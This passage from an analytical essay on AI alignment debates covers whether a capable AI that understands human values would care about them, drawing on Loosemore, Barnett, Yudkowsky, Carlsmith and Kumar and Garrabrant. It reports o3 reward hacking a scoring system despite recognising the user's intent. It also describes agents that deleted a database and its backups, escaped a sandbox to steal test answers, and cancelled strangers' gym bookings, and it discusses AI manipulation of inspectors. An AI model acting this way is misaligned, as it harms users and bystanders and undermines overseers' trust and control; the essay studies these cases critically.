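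Bensinger also argues that intelligence helps with nearly every goal, while caring about humans helps with hardly any. The second claim depends on how much the machine needs us. As long as people can pay it, repair it or switch it off, treating them well is useful for many purposes. As its power grows, the machine loses this reason to treat us well, along with one of its reasons to understand us.

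### Loosemore's objection

Pinker called such stories self-refuting, and Loosemore (2014) makes a similar objection at greater length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI ordered to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and ignores their protests. Loosemore sees a glaring inconsistency in an AI that is clever enough to be unstoppable yet thinks benevolence could mean forcing people into something violently against their will.

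Loosemore's main argument is that the nanny would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to stop a search before finding the best answer. So when its programmers tell it that the drip is a terrible mistake, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong somewhere. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that no coherent intelligence could both hold this doctrine and know how fallible it is.

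He predicts that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and repair itself. It would adopt a design in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision, so that no single badly worded goal could dominate. He thinks human minds work this way, and cites the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously* replies that the nanny need not think itself infallible. It can understand the protests, correctly conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, and still pursue it, because they didn't program it to want what they wanted. Similarly, a burglar already knows that the television belongs to someone else, so hearing the owner say so gives him no new reason to put it down.

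The reply works if the nanny's goal is separate from its knowledge. The nanny, knowing that it makes mistakes, would then check whether the drip produces the brain states it is aiming for, but it would have no reason to aim for something else. If its goal is instead to bring about whatever people mean by "happiness", the drip rests on a false belief about what they mean, and greater intelligence should correct that belief. Loosemore is right that somebody could build a machine of the second kind, but he hasn't shown that every intelligent machine would turn itself into one. The seven billion humans he uses as examples are not reassuring either, since people often know what others want and ignore it.

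Requiring the machine to respect people's objections is also harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device that resets time until it gets an outcome its user has specified. The user can press a button if the result is upsetting, and the device treats any future in which the button is pressed as extremely bad. But a future in which a burning beam crushes the user just before they reach the button would still count as good, because nobody presses it. Loosemore asks why a machine ordered to consult its programmers would rewire their brains before consulting them. It wouldn't if its orders were to ask first and accept the answer. But if its orders were to make sure the programmers approve, it could carry them out either by changing the plan or by rewiring the programmers' brains.

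### Barnett and the language models

By 2023, some AI systems could discuss human values sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that this should make researchers at MIRI more optimistic. He accepted that these researchers had never expected a superintelligence to be too stupid to understand us. But he distinguished understanding human values from specifying them, which means having a reliable way to find out how good an outcome is. An AI that understood our values but kept quiet or lied about them would still leave us without a specification.

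Barnett gave evidence that MIRI had expected specification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people intended and could judge outcomes in plain words nearly as well as an average person. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had thought, but that making an AI care about them remained a separate problem.

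Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans would approve of. In his argument, the complexity of our values mattered because a more detailed goal is harder to get into a machine's preferences, no matter how easily the machine can predict it.

Another reply was that a programmer could also write a very short instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks telephones have brought us much closer to safe AI. Defenders of Barnett answered that a stranger on the telephone is slower than the machine and doesn't know what it is planning, whereas a language model inside the machine could share its knowledge and follow its reasoning. This difference makes the language model a much more useful adviser to a machine that wants advice, but it doesn't explain why the machine would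 want it.

Some of the disagreement is about whether GPT-4 already cared. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 may only predict human morality, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour has generalised in the ordinary way, as we would assume of a person. The analogy with a person is weaker than it looks, because a system that learned from human writing could produce kind words with or without anything like kindness behind them. But the same doubt applies to confident claims that GPT-4 only predicts human morality.

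People also disagree about how much an AI would have to care. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a little care would be enough only if it was exactly the right kind. They say people would flourish in a world reshaped by a superintelligence only if flourishing people were part of the outcome it liked best. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that we needn't build an AI that reshapes the world according to its own preferences. He thinks it would be enough if the AI followed instructions and firmly rejected any option that involved going rogue, and that this leaves much more room for error. Carlsmith's target is easier to describe, but the AI would still have to be motivated to follow its instructions as well as understand them.

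### Machines that miss the point

Existing AI systems sometimes act against intentions that they can describe correctly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. The model instead planned to find the answer that the scoring system had already worked out and hand it back. When the testers asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time.

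This is a small but clear case of a model knowing what the user wanted and not doing it, though newer models have long since followed o3. When asked, o3 could recognise the user's intention, but its answers don't show whether that intention played any part in its planning beforehand. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought that its tricks were what the user wanted.

Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), explain such behaviour differently. They think AI still can't grasp the unstated conditions that any ordinary person would take for granted in a request. They describe three incidents from 2026. One AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An OpenAI model taking a hacking test escaped from its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. A third agent got its user into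 a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

Either explanation fits the gym booking. The agent may not have realised that its user wouldn't want this, or it may have been able to work that out and booked the class anyway. The visitor had the same problem with the woman who ate on the tenth day, because behaviour alone doesn't show which part of a mind produced it. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. This measure would be a useful warning, but the remedy depends on the cause. More background knowledge would help an agent that had misunderstood, but an agent that could already work out its user's wishes might only become better at securing a place in the class.

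### Observers that see no minds

An observer might also fail to recognise that there is anyone here to care about. Szocik and Abylkasymova consider extraterrestrials who can't tell that humans are intelligent, and argue that this would be better for us than being recognised.

They borrow one of their reasons from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would attack each other out of mutual fear. In a well-known theory about extraterrestrials, every civilisation tries to exterminate the others because it expects them to be planning the same. A visitor that took us for unintelligent animals would have no such fear. It might protect us because we are alive, just as space agencies try not to contaminate planets that may have traces of life. In that case, we would be worse off if the visitor accepted an ethical theory that gives more weight to cleverer creatures.

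The same indifference could be dangerous. A spacecraft might kill people as it landed, and its crew might notice them no more than we notice insects on a road. Szocik and Abylkasymova also imagine a more cautious visitor that destroys all life it finds, in case some of it evolves into a rival. Seeming stupid wouldn't protect us from such a visitor, so we would have to appear lifeless.

The paper claims that a visitor of the first kind would never harm us on purpose, but this depends on the assumption that the visitor wants nothing from Earth. A visitor that did want something could harm us without fearing us or thinking us intelligent, just as farmers cut down wheat. A visitor that valued life in general might also decide that Earth's other species would do better without us, much as conservationists poison rats on islands to save seabirds. Knowing that we have plans and can suffer might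 give it a reason to spare us, but only if it cared about such things.

### Manipulation and simulated people

An observer's understanding can also endanger the subject. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, warn that an AI with a good psychological model of humans could use it to infer which mistakes we will make and which loopholes we will overlook. They argue that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. This is more convincing for detailed models than for simple ones, since a program that predicts how many people will catch the 8.15 bus has some model of humans but could hardly use it to deceive anyone. Influence also doesn't always require much understanding, since AI persuaders have changed people's minds mostly by giving them a lot of information.

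Even an AI with no wish to deceive could mislead us. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using one to design a city's transport system. If it knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, and its design looks good to human inspectors, that is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has also learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, so the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence. Their inspection becomes less independent as the AI understands them better. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

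The other danger is to people who exist only inside the observer. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, takes its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm that a machine does just by thinking. Suppose an AI is trying to predict a man called Fred, who may be unhappy. It might run thousands or millions of hypotheses about him. If a hypothesis is detailed enough, it may be a person, though not Fred, and *Mindcrime* notes that an unhappy version might really suffer. When new evidence ruled that version out, the AI would delete it.

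The visitor did something similar when it ran a copy of the fasting woman, darkened her sky, and reset her to try again. If the copy was conscious, each trial left her hungry and bewildered for an afternoon and then erased her memory of it. A visitor that ran 10,000 trials to learn how to spare the original woman some discomfort might cause far more suffering than it prevented.

Nobody knows how detailed a simulation must be before this happens, or whether a program can be conscious at all. An observer that predicts people from their beliefs and desires may never need so much detail. Yudkowsky has suggested looking for a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know", and running only the first kind. The test could safely put many harmless programs in the second group, as long as it never put a person in the first. The hard part is that the first group would also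 have to include some programs good enough to predict humans. Asking a superintelligence to devise the test might defeat the purpose, because it might simulate conscious people to find the answer.

### Building AI that doesn't model us

Kumar and Garrabrant respond to these dangers by proposing more research on capable AI that models humans as little as possible. Researchers could start by training a system in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. It might learn to prove theorems or build things atom by atom. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a related idea, an AI that is excellent with material objects but can't model minds beyond an approved level of detail. Its designers would hope to prevent mindcrime and keep the AI from manipulating its programmers. If anyone built such a machine, it would be a counterexample to the built-in reading, since it would have great power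 over matter and very little understanding of people.

The main difficulty with a machine that doesn't model people is getting it to do anything useful. Most of what we want from a powerful machine depends on what people are like, and a written specification nearly always leaves out something we care about. The usual solution is to have the machine work out what we meant, which requires a model of us. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to see how to avoid such a model, and that even a set of puzzles reveals something about the people who chose them. They add that a machine that does model humans had better model them very well.

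In their transport system, for example, a planner with information only about vehicles, roads and passenger numbers could produce a timetable that met every listed requirement. But during the fast, that timetable might take half the buses out of service for cleaning just before sunset, when the whole city is trying to get home to eat.
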